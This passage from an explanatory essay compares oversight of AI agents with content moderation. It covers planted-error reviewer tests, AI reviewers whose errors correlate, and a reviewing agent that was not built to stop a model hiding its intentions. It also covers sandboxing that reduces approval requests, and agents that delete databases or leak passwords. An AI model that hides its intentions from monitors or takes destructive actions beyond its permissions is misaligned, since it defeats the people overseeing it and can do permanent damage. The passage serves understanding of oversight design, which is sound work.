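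Planted errors can also measure review of long work, but each test takes much more of the reviewers' time than it does in moderation. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) planted 36 errors in a research paper written by an AI agent, then gave machine-learning researchers the paper, its code and an hour to find the errors. Some of them also had an AI auditing tool. An hour allows 100 seconds for each error, if a reader does nothing else and knows where to look. A moderation auditor could plant 100 false flags in a day's queue, and the reviewers would need only minutes to judge them all.

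A long proof in a specialised field is even harder to review. A reader without the training can look at every line and not know whether it follows from the one before. If the proof is written in a formal language, software can check each step, and a person then has to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. Moderators have no equivalent software to verify that a post is an insult, but one who speaks the language of the post can usually tell without it.

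A platform can usually restore a post it removed by mistake, but an AI agent that deletes a database or publishes a password may do permanent damage. The case for checking before the action is therefore stronger for such agents than for most posts. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. That principle leaves open whether a person must approve each action, check samples or only be able to stop the system.

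A second AI can check the first without getting tired, but it may repeat the first one's mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for people paired with a model. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewing agent doesn't guarantee security and wasn't built to stop a model that hides its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

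Software can also limit how many decisions reach a person. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, and more than half of the answers were about making agents' actions restricted, visible or reversible. In OpenAI's case, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions already ran within a restricted area. After the reviewing agent had handled the rest, Codex stopped to ask the user three times instead of 720. Users have more reason to read each request when there are only three, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they decide correctly.
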